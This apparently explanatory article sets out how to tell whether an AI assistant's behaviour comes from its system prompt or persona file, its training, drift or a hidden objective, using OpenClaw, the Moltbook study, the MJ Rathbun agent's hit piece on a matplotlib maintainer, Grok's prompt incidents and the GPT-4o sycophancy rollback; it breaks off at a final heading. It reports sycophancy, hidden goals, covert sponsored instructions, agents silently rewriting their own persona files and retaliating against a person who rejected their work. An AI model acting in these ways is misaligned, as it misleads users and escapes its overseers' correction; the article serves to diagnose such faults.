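# How to tell whether an AI assistant's behaviour comes from its persona, its training or a drifted goal

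## What can cause an assistant's behaviour, and who can see it

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes by predicting how a text continues, piece by piece. Many assistants now also keep notes on their user between sessions, search the web, send email and work through long tasks alone. People usually call them agents when they work this way.

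An assistant sometimes does things its user never asked for, such as flattering the user, nudging a decision one way or ignoring an instruction. The cause may be a line in its instructions that the user cannot see, a habit that training rewarded, a shift that developed during a long session, or an aim that training left in the model and that the model does not disclose. The remedy depends on the cause. An operator can delete a line of instructions in a minute, but removing a trained habit takes more training.

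In an invented example, a user has spent two weeks working with a personal assistant on a plan for a meal-delivery service. Every order loses money, according to the plan's own figures. One evening the user pastes in the latest version and asks for an opinion. The assistant calls the idea exciting, praises the name and the choice of neighbourhood, and offers to draft a pitch to investors, but doesn't mention the loss. The user saves that evening's transcript and wonders why the assistant keeps praising a weak plan.

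### The layers behind one reply

A model receives one long text and continues it. Apart from some randomness, what it writes depends on its weights and that text. The weights are the numbers inside the network that pre-training and post-training set. Any later influence on what the model writes comes through the text.

In pre-training, the developer (the company that builds the model) trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, the base model has to represent what David wants and what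 Linda doesn't know. A base model can therefore already write many kinds of people, presumably including flatterers and blunt critics.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer runs it through dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely. Human raters supply the preferences, and a second model trained to predict them, called a reward model, can then score answers in bulk. Triantoro points out in *AIs have 'personalities'* that raters at different companies shape different characters, because they reward qualities such as warmth and caution.

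Developers also use post-training to give a model a character deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct that the company intends for Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how outsiders first saw such a text by accident, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of Claude's values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was used in training, and the company published the full constitution in January 2026. It runs to over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), more than ten times the length of the instructions that Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.5, so someone who read only those instructions would have missed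 most of the written character.

The system prompt is the first layer of plain text. It contains instructions that come before the conversation, and users often cannot see it. Its main author is usually the operator, the person or company that deploys the assistant. (OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer", which is easily confused with the company that trains the model.) According to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI can also insert its own system messages above the operator's. Users may be unaware of both, and operators may be unaware of OpenAI's. Some agent software is more open. OpenClaw loads a persona file called SOUL.md into the system prompt at each session, and a user who runs the software is also its operator and can read and rewrite that file.

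OpenAI ranks these instructions, with a few fixed "root" rules at the top, followed by its own system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* goes through the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec rule by rule. In that edition, "Don't be sycophantic" is a user-level default, so both operators and users can explicitly override it. OpenAI commits not to let customization override anything above a guideline in its own consumer products. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it.

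The next two possible causes are stored memory and tool results. Stored memory is text that the assistant's software saved in earlier sessions and adds to the model's input in later ones. Tool results include web pages and the output of database queries. A stranger may have written these and planted instructions in them, so OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default.

Even the last layer, the current conversation, can be partly hidden. Some of OpenAI's models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, but users and operators see at most a summary of it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software removes parts of it, and the user may not know which. Operators can also send the model "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote.

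For a typical commercial assistant, whose model stays on the developer's servers, the positions are roughly these:

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Developer | Developer |
| Post-training | Developer | Developer; others only what it publishes |
| System prompt and persona file | Developer and operator; the user when user and operator are the same person | Each author its own part; the user often none of it |
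| Stored memory | Operator's software; the user where the product allows edits | Operator; the user where the product displays it |
| Tool results | Whoever runs the website, database or program | Operator; the user in some products |
| Current conversation | User and assistant; the operator can insert turns | User and operator, without the hidden chain of thought |

An outside auditor, who works for none of these parties, has no automatic right to any of this and depends on the access that the developer or operator grants. Black-box access lets the auditor see only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes the weights and the internal activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes a text.

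A user of a finished product has less than full black-box access because part of the input is hidden. An auditor who rents the same model directly can't see the weights either, but is in a much stronger position because they can write the system prompt, ask the same question a hundred times and change one sentence between runs. Some developers release their weights, which gives anyone with the hardware white-box access. But operators of open-weight models can remove prompt filters and other controls that act while the model runs, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM Persona Unlearning*. Operators can also retrain the model. Either change may make the assistant in the product differ from the one the developer tested.

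### Persona, flattery, drift and hidden objectives

A configured persona is the character, tone and priorities that a developer, operator or user gives an assistant in written instructions. Li and colleagues instead define a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, and treat the system prompt as only a means of eliciting it. Those tendencies can differ from what the instructions describe. Triantoro similarly distinguishes designed from perceived personality, and notes that an assistant designed to seem helpful may come across as overly flattering.

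Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user wants to hear when the facts do not justify the shift. An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by kindly saying that the meal service loses money on every order. The word describes the behaviour, whatever its cause. Training often causes it, but Li and colleagues produce it with a system prompt that asks for unconditional agreement. The question "Is it the persona or is it sycophancy?" can therefore be badly formed, because the answer may be both.

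Configured behaviour can still be harmful or undisclosed. An operator can instruct an assistant to serve the operator against the user, and also instruct it not to reveal this. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports an experiment in which a system prompt gave a model a secret desire to harm the user. The model's answers looked ordinary enough that other models set to classify them did not flag them.

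Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure, during use, from its assigned objective. Persona drift is the same kind of departure from a character. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu et al. in which some conversations, including emotional ones, moved models away from their usual assistant character and made their behaviour less assistant-like. The two kinds of drift easily occur together. A sober adviser that turns into a cheerleader over two weeks has drifted from its persona. If it has also stopped checking the figures as the user asked, it has drifted from its goal too.

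A hidden objective is a goal that the model learned in training, pursues, and does not disclose when asked. It is in the weights before the first message arrives, so starting a fresh session does not remove it. Drift, by contrast, comes from changes in the text the model is given, such as a longer conversation or a new memory entry, because the weights do not change during ordinary use. Clearing that text should remove the drift. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a hidden objective may affect behaviour only under certain conditions. If those conditions first arise on day ten, a user will see something that looks very much like drift.

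### One character picked out of many

There may be no clear boundary between a persona and a goal under what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. On their account, an LLM learns to simulate many characters in pre-training. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users talk with it much as they might talk with a character in a story the model is writing. Marks and colleagues say that the idea predates their essay.

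The formal statement, in the copy of *The persona selection model* posted to a discussion forum, is about probabilities. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Is it helpful? Rude? Manipulative? Each training example, a prompt $x$ with a reinforced answer $y$, then works as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would have answered $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. For a hypothesis $h$ about the character, and treating the examples as independent, one can write this as

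$$P(h \mid \text{training}) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

What comes out is still a distribution over characters, so the system prompt and the conversation go on shifting it at run time. (The strictest version, on which a trained model does nothing except predict text from an updated distribution, strikes Marks and colleagues as somewhat too strong for the evidence.)

The account explains some odd results. Betley et al. trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express desires to harm humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In later experiments the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, and the effect on other conversations disappeared. The code was much the same in both cases, but in the first it was what a malicious character would write, and in the second it was what someone following instructions would write. Anthropic worries about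 the same mechanism on a smaller scale. If it taught Claude to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might generalize to being the sort of entity that puts protecting itself from blame first.

For example, suppose post-training rewards enthusiastic answers to people's creative work. A kind mentor would give such answers, but so would a salesman or a lonely companion who wants the visitor to stay. The reward strengthens all of these characters, though they have different goals. On this account, goals are part of a character, as are its tone and sense of humour, so training that changes the tone can also introduce a goal.

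Conversely, what looks like a hidden goal can be part of a character the model is playing. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of a reply for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The more likely source is fiction and commentary about AI, where the paperclip-making machine is a stock figure.

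Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and one of their examples gives a reason to doubt that it explains everything. If post-training maximized user engagement, the model might learn a simple routine for switching between several personas. It would estimate how likely the user is to be getting bored and change persona when the estimate gets too high. The whole system would then work to hold the user's attention, even though no single persona had that aim. An investigator who questioned each persona might find nothing, because none of them would have anything to hide.

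That routine is hypothetical, but Marks and colleagues ran a real experiment. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a human tosses a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the human's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while across many such pairs the base model typically stayed near even odds. So post-training had changed what the model writes outside the Assistant's own lines. The experiment doesn't show whether the model has preferences beneath the character or the character's traits merely leak into other text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues more firmly that the theory already leaves out part of what AI systems do, and that later systems will not fit it completely either.

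### Four explanations for one evening of praise

Back to the meal-delivery plan. At least four stories fit the saved transcript.

- The operator sells the assistant as a coach for new founders, and the system prompt contains an instruction to encourage them.
- No such instruction exists. In post-training, raters preferred answers that approved of their ideas, and the habit carries over to business plans.
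- In the first days the assistant did point out the loss on each order. Two weeks of shared enthusiasm then shifted it, and now it doesn't.
- Training that rewarded frequent use left the model with a hidden objective of keeping the user engaged. Praise brings the user back.

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the first makes the evidence more probable than the second does. All four explanations make praise probable, so the praise doesn't help to tell them apart. Finer details can also fit more than one explanation. For example, an engagement objective and an ordinary coaching persona would both lead the assistant to sign off by suggesting another session tomorrow.

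The complete record of the two weeks would be better evidence than one evening's conversation, but it would not establish the cause either. If the criticism faded after day four, drift could explain it, but the user may also have objected to the criticism that day, and a sycophantic model may have given in. The operator may have rewritten the system prompt that morning, or an engagement objective may have begun to affect the replies when the user first talked of giving up. None of these causes would necessarily show in the text the user can see.

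The causes also overlap inside the model. Chen et al., in work on "persona vectors" that Marks and colleagues review, found patterns of activation that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and found that training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can each strengthen them. Three of the four stories could therefore involve the same trait. The second and fourth are also close for a commercial reason. In a study that Triantoro describes, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when it gave them excessively agreeable advice. If they also return to it more often, a developer that rewards approval and one that rewards engagement will train the assistant to give much the same praise.

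The model may also have missed the loss. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) sorts the misbehaviour of AI agents by source, and two of its categories involve no bad aim: limits of the model's ability, and faults elsewhere in the system, such as a tool that returns the wrong data. An assistant that misread the cost column, or never received it because the software had cut part of the conversation, would praise the plan without any intent to mislead.

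More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. An instruction to be encouraging may affect a model much more if its training rewarded empty praise than if its training punished it. The useful question is then how much the praise would change if only the instruction were removed. Answering it takes a controlled comparison, in which an investigator changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed. The user with the saved transcript can usually make only some of those changes.

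## Behaviour set by system prompts and persona files

Written instructions are the easiest of these causes to test, because anyone who can edit them can remove a line and run the assistant again. OpenClaw gives its operators unusually full control over these instructions. Its agents run on the operator's own computer or a rented one, exchange messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, and get their character and working rules from a folder of plain text files.

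### What the model receives at the start of a session

Someone who installs this kind of software first answers set-up questions, a step known as hatching. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that the software keeps the answers, such as the agent's name and style of reply, in text files. These files work as suggestions to the model, and later text in the conversation can override them. The files give the agent no new abilities.

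Four of OpenClaw's files matter most here:

- SOUL.md is the persona file, for tone, opinions, humour and bluntness.
- AGENTS.md holds the working rules, such as how to behave in a group chat and what to write down.
- USER.md describes the agent's owner.
- MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, which the agent can add to.

OpenClaw builds a new system prompt for every run. According to its documentation page *System prompt*, the prompt begins with fixed sections on topics such as tools, safety and the working folder, followed by the contents of the files. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* also instructs the agent to read SOUL.md, USER.md, MEMORY.md and the last two days of notes before it responds to anything.

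That makes two routes by which a persona can reach the model, and descriptions of the software don't always agree on which one applies. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by a research group at Northeastern University, has SOUL.md already in the prompt when the agent starts, and a few lines later has the agent reading the file as its first action. The difference matters to an investigator, because an agent can skip an action. (An older copy of OpenClaw's *System prompt* has the software inserting the files on every turn, with some exceptions.)

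The SOUL.md file on disk may differ from what the model saw. By default, OpenClaw cuts any file longer than 20,000 characters, so the model may not see the end of a long one. The command `/context list` shows how much of each file went into the prompt. A hook, which is a small add-on program, can also swap SOUL.md for a different persona while the prompt is being built. When the main agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper gets AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md but not SOUL.md, so a strange message from a helper may have nothing to do with the persona file. Some of the prompt comes from OpenClaw itself rather than the operator or the agent. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, for example, OpenClaw can add its own block of guidance, with an optional setting for a friendlier tone, so the reason an agent has become overly friendly may not be in SOUL.md.

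### When the agent edits its own persona file

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starter text for new agents, ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." The agent has the tools to do this, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that agents of this type can read and change their instruction files in the middle of a session. They can also do it while nobody is watching. OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals to check email, feeds and pending tasks, and in the January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues examined, the chat window didn't show these background turns by default.

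Let $p_t$ stand for the persona file in session $t$ and $e_t$ for everything the agent meets during that session. If the agent may rewrite the file, then

$$p_{t+1} = f(p_t, e_t),$$

where $f$ is the agent's own editing. The character can therefore change from one session to the next. Suppose the file contains a line in favour of pushing back. The agent gets into more arguments, the arguments go into its notes, and the next edit may well make the line stronger. Or it may not: after a bad week the same agent could write itself a reminder to be polite. Nothing in the formula pushes the file in a particular direction.

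Starting a fresh session is a simple test for drift, but it is unreliable when an assistant can edit its own persona file. The new session clears the conversation but reloads the edited file, so the changed behaviour persists and looks as if it were built into the model. A better test is to restore an earlier version of the file, if someone has kept one. OpenClaw recommends storing the folder in git, a program that records changes to files, but the example commands in its default AGENTS.md page add only AGENTS.md. An operator who copied them exactly would have no history of SOUL.md.

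The template requires the agent to tell the user when it changes the file, but that requirement is a line in the same file, so an edit could remove it. OpenClaw acknowledges this kind of weakness in its prompt's safety guidance, which it calls advisory, and points operators to tool restrictions and approval steps for anything they need to enforce.

Operators sometimes ask an agent to edit its own persona file. OpenClaw's guide to writing personas includes a request they can paste into the chat, which tells the agent to rewrite SOUL.md to call for stronger opinions, shorter answers and fewer corporate phrases, and to allow swearing. OpenClaw supplies the ideas and the operator decides to use them, but the agent chooses much of the wording. A line in a persona file that sounds machine-written may therefore be there because a person wanted it.

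### Changing one file and holding the rest fixed

Whoever wrote it, the effect of a persona file can be measured in the same way. Choose some countable behaviour $B$. Run the same model $m$ on the same task $t$ with the original file $p_0$ and with an altered file $p_1$, many times each, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The effect of the change is the difference between the averages:

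$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[B \mid p_1, m, t] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid p_0, m, t].$$

The system prompt in the meal-delivery example might contain a line about encouraging new founders. To test its effect, the operator submits the plan fifty times with the line and fifty times without it, and counts the replies that mention the loss on every order. If the count rises from 5 with the line to 40 without it, the line was suppressing most of the criticism, and restoring it should bring back the old behaviour. If the count rises only to 8, the operator should look for another cause, starting with the model's training.

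Keeping everything else the same is fiddly. Each run has to start from the same notes, conversation history and model version. With an OpenClaw agent, the operator also has to block it from editing its files, or the first run will alter the conditions of the second. It helps to replace the deleted line with a neutral one of similar length, in case the model reacts to the shorter prompt rather than the missing instruction.

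A large difference means that the line matters for this model, but its author may not have wanted the result, and the line may not have the same effect on another model. Running both versions of the file on a second model would show whether the effect is the same there. This test can mislead when training has tied a behaviour to a particular prompt, because deleting the prompt stops the behaviour even though its cause is in the weights.

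### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University ran this kind of comparison outside the laboratory in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and comment. One agent kept the default files. Four differed from it in SOUL.md, four in the underlying model and four in AGENTS.md. The software started a session for each agent roughly every twenty minutes for a week, for a total of about 400 sessions each. No agent could edit its own SOUL.md.

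The four personas were deliberately very different. "Oracle" was meant to speak rarely but with certainty, "Explainer" was a talkative helper, "Contrarian" liked to argue, and "Mirror" was agreeable and reserved. These and the default agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What differed | Mean words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities joined |
|---|---|---|---|
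| Nothing (default agent) | 91.93 | 10.84 | 8 |
| SOUL.md (four agents) | 9.30 to 261.47 | 3.20 to 32.70 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (four agents) | 95.60 to 215.87 | 13.62 to 20.21 | 1 to 6 |
| AGENTS.md (four agents) | 66.24 to 93.15 | 4.84 to 6.99 | 4 to 11 |

With the model held fixed, the Explainer agent wrote about 28 times as many words per message as the Oracle agent, and Contrarian used more than four times as many disagreement phrases as Mirror. Message length varied much less across models, from 91.93 words to 215.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, counting the default agent on Gemini. A persona file can therefore greatly change how an agent writes on a live forum full of other agents.

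Wilson and colleagues call the persona file the dominant lever, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Their later statement that no layer dominates universally seems more accurate. They chose four personas to be as different as possible, then compared the spread among them with the spread among four commercially available models, which nobody had chosen for being extreme. An instruction to be terse will produce terse messages, so a wide spread among the personas was likely. With four milder personas, the spread might have been smaller than the spread between models.

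The study's biggest weakness is that each condition had only one agent. The four hundred sessions are not independent, because an agent keeps its conversation history from one session to the next, so an accident on the first day can affect the rest of the week. Without a second Oracle or a second Explainer, nobody can tell how much two agents with identical files would have differed. This hardly matters for a difference in length as large as 9 versus 261 words, but it matters a lot for the subtler findings. "Ghost", a cautious agent with no memory between sessions, visited eleven communities, while an equally cautious agent with memory visited four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits and so wanders more widely. But the two agents with high autonomy showed the opposite pattern, with the one without memory visiting five communities and the one with memory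 visiting eight. That reversal could be a real interaction or chance.

The agents' wake-up prompts varied as well as their files. The default agent and the persona agents received a prompt that mentioned the SOUL.md personality. The agents with different models received a plainer prompt to engage with the platform, and those with different working rules received one that mentioned those rules. The default agent is therefore not a clean baseline for either of the last two groups. All four agents with different models used more disagreement phrases than the default agent, and all four with different rules used fewer. Wilson and colleagues attribute these patterns to the model and the AGENTS.md text, but the wording of the wake-up prompt might have contributed to both.

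The measures also limit how well the study can tell causes apart. Wilson and colleagues counted words, question marks, hedges, phrases such as "I disagree" and "however", and communities visited. Contrarian scored highest on disagreement because its file called for debate. But a count of "but" and "however" can't show what an agent would do, such as whether Contrarian would have pursued a dispute beyond the forum or ignored an order to stop. A comparison of goals would have to give the agent a goal and an obstacle to reaching it.

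### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Something similar happened by accident in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has around 130 million downloads a month. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. Willison, writing at the time, described the change as a minor performance improvement for a task the project had labelled as good for beginners. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to vouch for it. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had gone through his earlier contributions, and it accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness.

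Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts that began with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). By the third post, he had narrowed the possible explanations to two. Either someone had instructed the agent to retaliate against people who got in its way, or the agent had started with harmless instructions and rewritten its own goals until they led it to attack.

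Shambaugh's best evidence at that point was a log of the account's public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work. Rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, over a 59-hour stretch from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The log is good evidence that no person was typing everything by hand, since a person would have needed to sleep. But it does little to decide between his two explanations, because an agent that had received a private message saying "write something about this man" would have left the same trace on GitHub as one that had received none.

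The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published in his fourth post, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers. The operator claimed to have sent it little except messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, by the operator's account, the only instruction was to act more professional. On the important question of whether the operator directed the agent, one sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip for "did not", because the sentences around it deny any direction.

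The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. It opens by calling the agent important and adds "Your a scientific programming God!" It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, not back down, call things out and champion free speech. Its one stated rule forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and permits everything else. Shambaugh finds it most remarkable that the file contains no trick for getting around a model's safety training and no order to harm anyone.

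One copy of OpenClaw's default persona file includes a rule to ask before acting externally when in doubt, and the template has a similar line about checking before public actions that nobody requested. Rathbun's file has neither, but OpenClaw has revised the default more than once, so the operator's starting copy may have been different. Many of the lines in Rathbun's file nearly match the ready-made request in OpenClaw's persona guide, including the ban on opening with "Great question", the mandatory brevity, the advice on swearing and the phrase about charm over cruelty.

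Shambaugh counts the machine-like style of many lines as evidence that the agent had edited its own file. The guide weakens that inference. If it was already available, the operator may have pasted in its request, and the agent would then have rewritten the file because it was told to, not because it had drifted. The guide has no date, so this is a guess. The lines about being a god, not standing down and free speech have no counterpart in the guide, and they look the most relevant to a public attack. Two of them have spelling mistakes that suggest a human typed them in a hurry. Yet the operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had entered the file.

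In The Shamblog, Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. In the first case, he thinks the truth lies somewhere between the operator having written a combative file and the agent having edited the file into that state. As evidence that the agent acted without direction, he cites the speed of the writing, its factual errors, the agent's later apology and the absence of further attacks. As evidence against, he notes that the operator waited six days to come forward, gave only a half-hearted apology and could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours. These are the estimates of one careful person, who was the target of the attack, and they don't come from a calculation that others could repeat.

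Much of the remaining evidence comes through the operator, whom nobody can identify or question. The SOUL.md file may be incomplete or invented. Rathbun's blog later carried a nearly matching copy, but the operator could post there too, so the copy doesn't independently confirm the file. No log of private messages or history of the file has come out, and nobody outside knows which of the several models wrote the attack. The agent's own account doesn't help, because in one comment it both credited its operator with telling it to stop arguing with maintainers and claimed to have deployed itself. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift and gave that as their reason for locking the persona files on Moltbook, but Shambaugh's posts leave open whether the agent's personality drifted.

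A controlled comparison could still narrow down the explanations. An investigator could load the published file into a sealed copy of OpenClaw, have a pretend maintainer reject the agent's code, and repeat this a few hundred times on each model the operator might have used. Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, suspects the lines about being a god and about free speech, which the investigator could test by removing them. If the agent published an attack in one run out of twenty, it would look quite plausible that the real agent acted without direction. If it never did so in thousands of runs, a private order would become the more likely explanation. Neither result would establish what happened in February, since the real agent had also accumulated weeks of notes and spent some time on Moltbook.

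### Grok, where the company could check

Elon Musk's company xAI attributed two episodes of misbehaviour by its chatbot Grok on the social network X to the instructions the bot had been given. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then started publishing Grok's prompts. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had fed the bot outdated instructions for about 16 hours.

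xAI said it ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, to find the lines responsible in July. The lines it named included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. These are worded about as mildly as "Don't stand down", but xAI had the exact text, the time of the change and the same model to run it on. Rathbun's investigators had none of these.

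xAI also described the faulty update as separate from the underlying language model. That may be correct as a description of where the edit was, but it doesn't clear the model. Another model with the same instructions might have been rude without praising Hitler, and only a comparison across models would tell. Outsiders, for their part, had to take the company's word for its experiments.

### Instructions written for someone else's benefit

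In both Grok incidents the behaviour was so bizarre that thousands of people noticed it. An operator with something to sell would ask for less conspicuous behaviour. Suppose a travel assistant's system prompt includes an instruction to favour one hotel chain whenever it fits the request, without mentioning the arrangement. A user asks for somewhere quiet near the station and gets one of the chain's hotels, described in the same helpful tone as everything else. The hotel may even be a good one, and nothing in the reply seems out of place.

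Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested whether 179 participants would notice personalized product advertisements that a chatbot worked into its answers. The participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the answers with hidden advertising to those without. When the chatbot disclosed its advertising, people tended not to click on the notice, and some tried to change their settings by asking the chatbot in ordinary language. The chatbot was experimental and the sample was modest, so we can't infer what share of users would miss a sponsored line in a commercial product. But the preference for answers with advertising suggests that we shouldn't count on users to protect themselves by noticing a drop in quality.

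A sponsored instruction is among the easiest causes to confirm for someone who can edit the prompt. They can replace the chain's name with a competitor's and ask for a hotel again, many times. If the assistant now recommends the competitor, the instruction is causing the recommendation. If it still recommends the first chain after they delete the instruction, the preference comes from somewhere else, perhaps training, the web pages it searched or a stored note. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a stored note, an agent reads an email in the background that recommends a certain version of a program, and days later it picks that version for a user who never saw the email.

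The traveller can't make the swap, because the operator controls the prompt. Statistical tests can sometimes estimate which of several candidate prompts is in use, but they need a large number of answers, and a traveller looking for one hotel will have only one.

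## Agreement and flattery learned in training

An assistant can favour its user's ideas without being instructed to. Suppose the operator of the meal-delivery adviser deletes the encouraging line, and the number of replies that mention the loss rises only from 5 in 50 to 8 in 50. Most of the omissions then have some other cause. Post-training is a likely one, because raters often prefer answers that agree with the person asking.

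### How agreement earns reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to their choices, often with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and only differences between scores matter. If raters choose 60% of the time an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it, the agreeing answer's score ends up about 0.41 higher, since $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

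Next, the developer trains the model to produce high-scoring answers without changing its behaviour too much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealized version of this step, which multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. A larger $\beta$ means that training favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

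Suppose, for illustration, that the model agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time before this step, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers another. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the model then agrees 27% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it multiplies them by $1.5^5$, about 7.6, and the model agrees 65% of the time, so a mild preference among raters can turn an occasional fault into the usual answer. But a model that initially agreed once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time, so the danger is greatest where the model already gave both answers fairly often.

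Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's error above a correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher for the rest. When the researchers drew several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, drawing more answers increased agreement on the first group of prompts and reduced it on the second.

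In the invented example, the developer could cancel the effect by subtracting 0.41 from the score of every answer that endorses the false claim. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a soft endorsement can look much like neutrality.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button in a chat app. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

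### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated one that was clearly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It also found that stored memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

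OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. The user trials tracked ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users had responded well.

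After two days of live use and user feedback, the fault was clear. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old version fairly tests the update as a whole, but it can't show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it gave a fuller account, which described several interacting changes.

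OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce flattery that it traces to training. Flattery that an instruction can suppress therefore wasn't necessarily caused by an instruction, though an outside investigator could easily assume it was.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said that behaviour and personality problems could block a launch even when user trials look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI made these commitments a week after launching the faulty update, and they don't establish how later models behave. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when that update went out.

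### Asking the question from both sides

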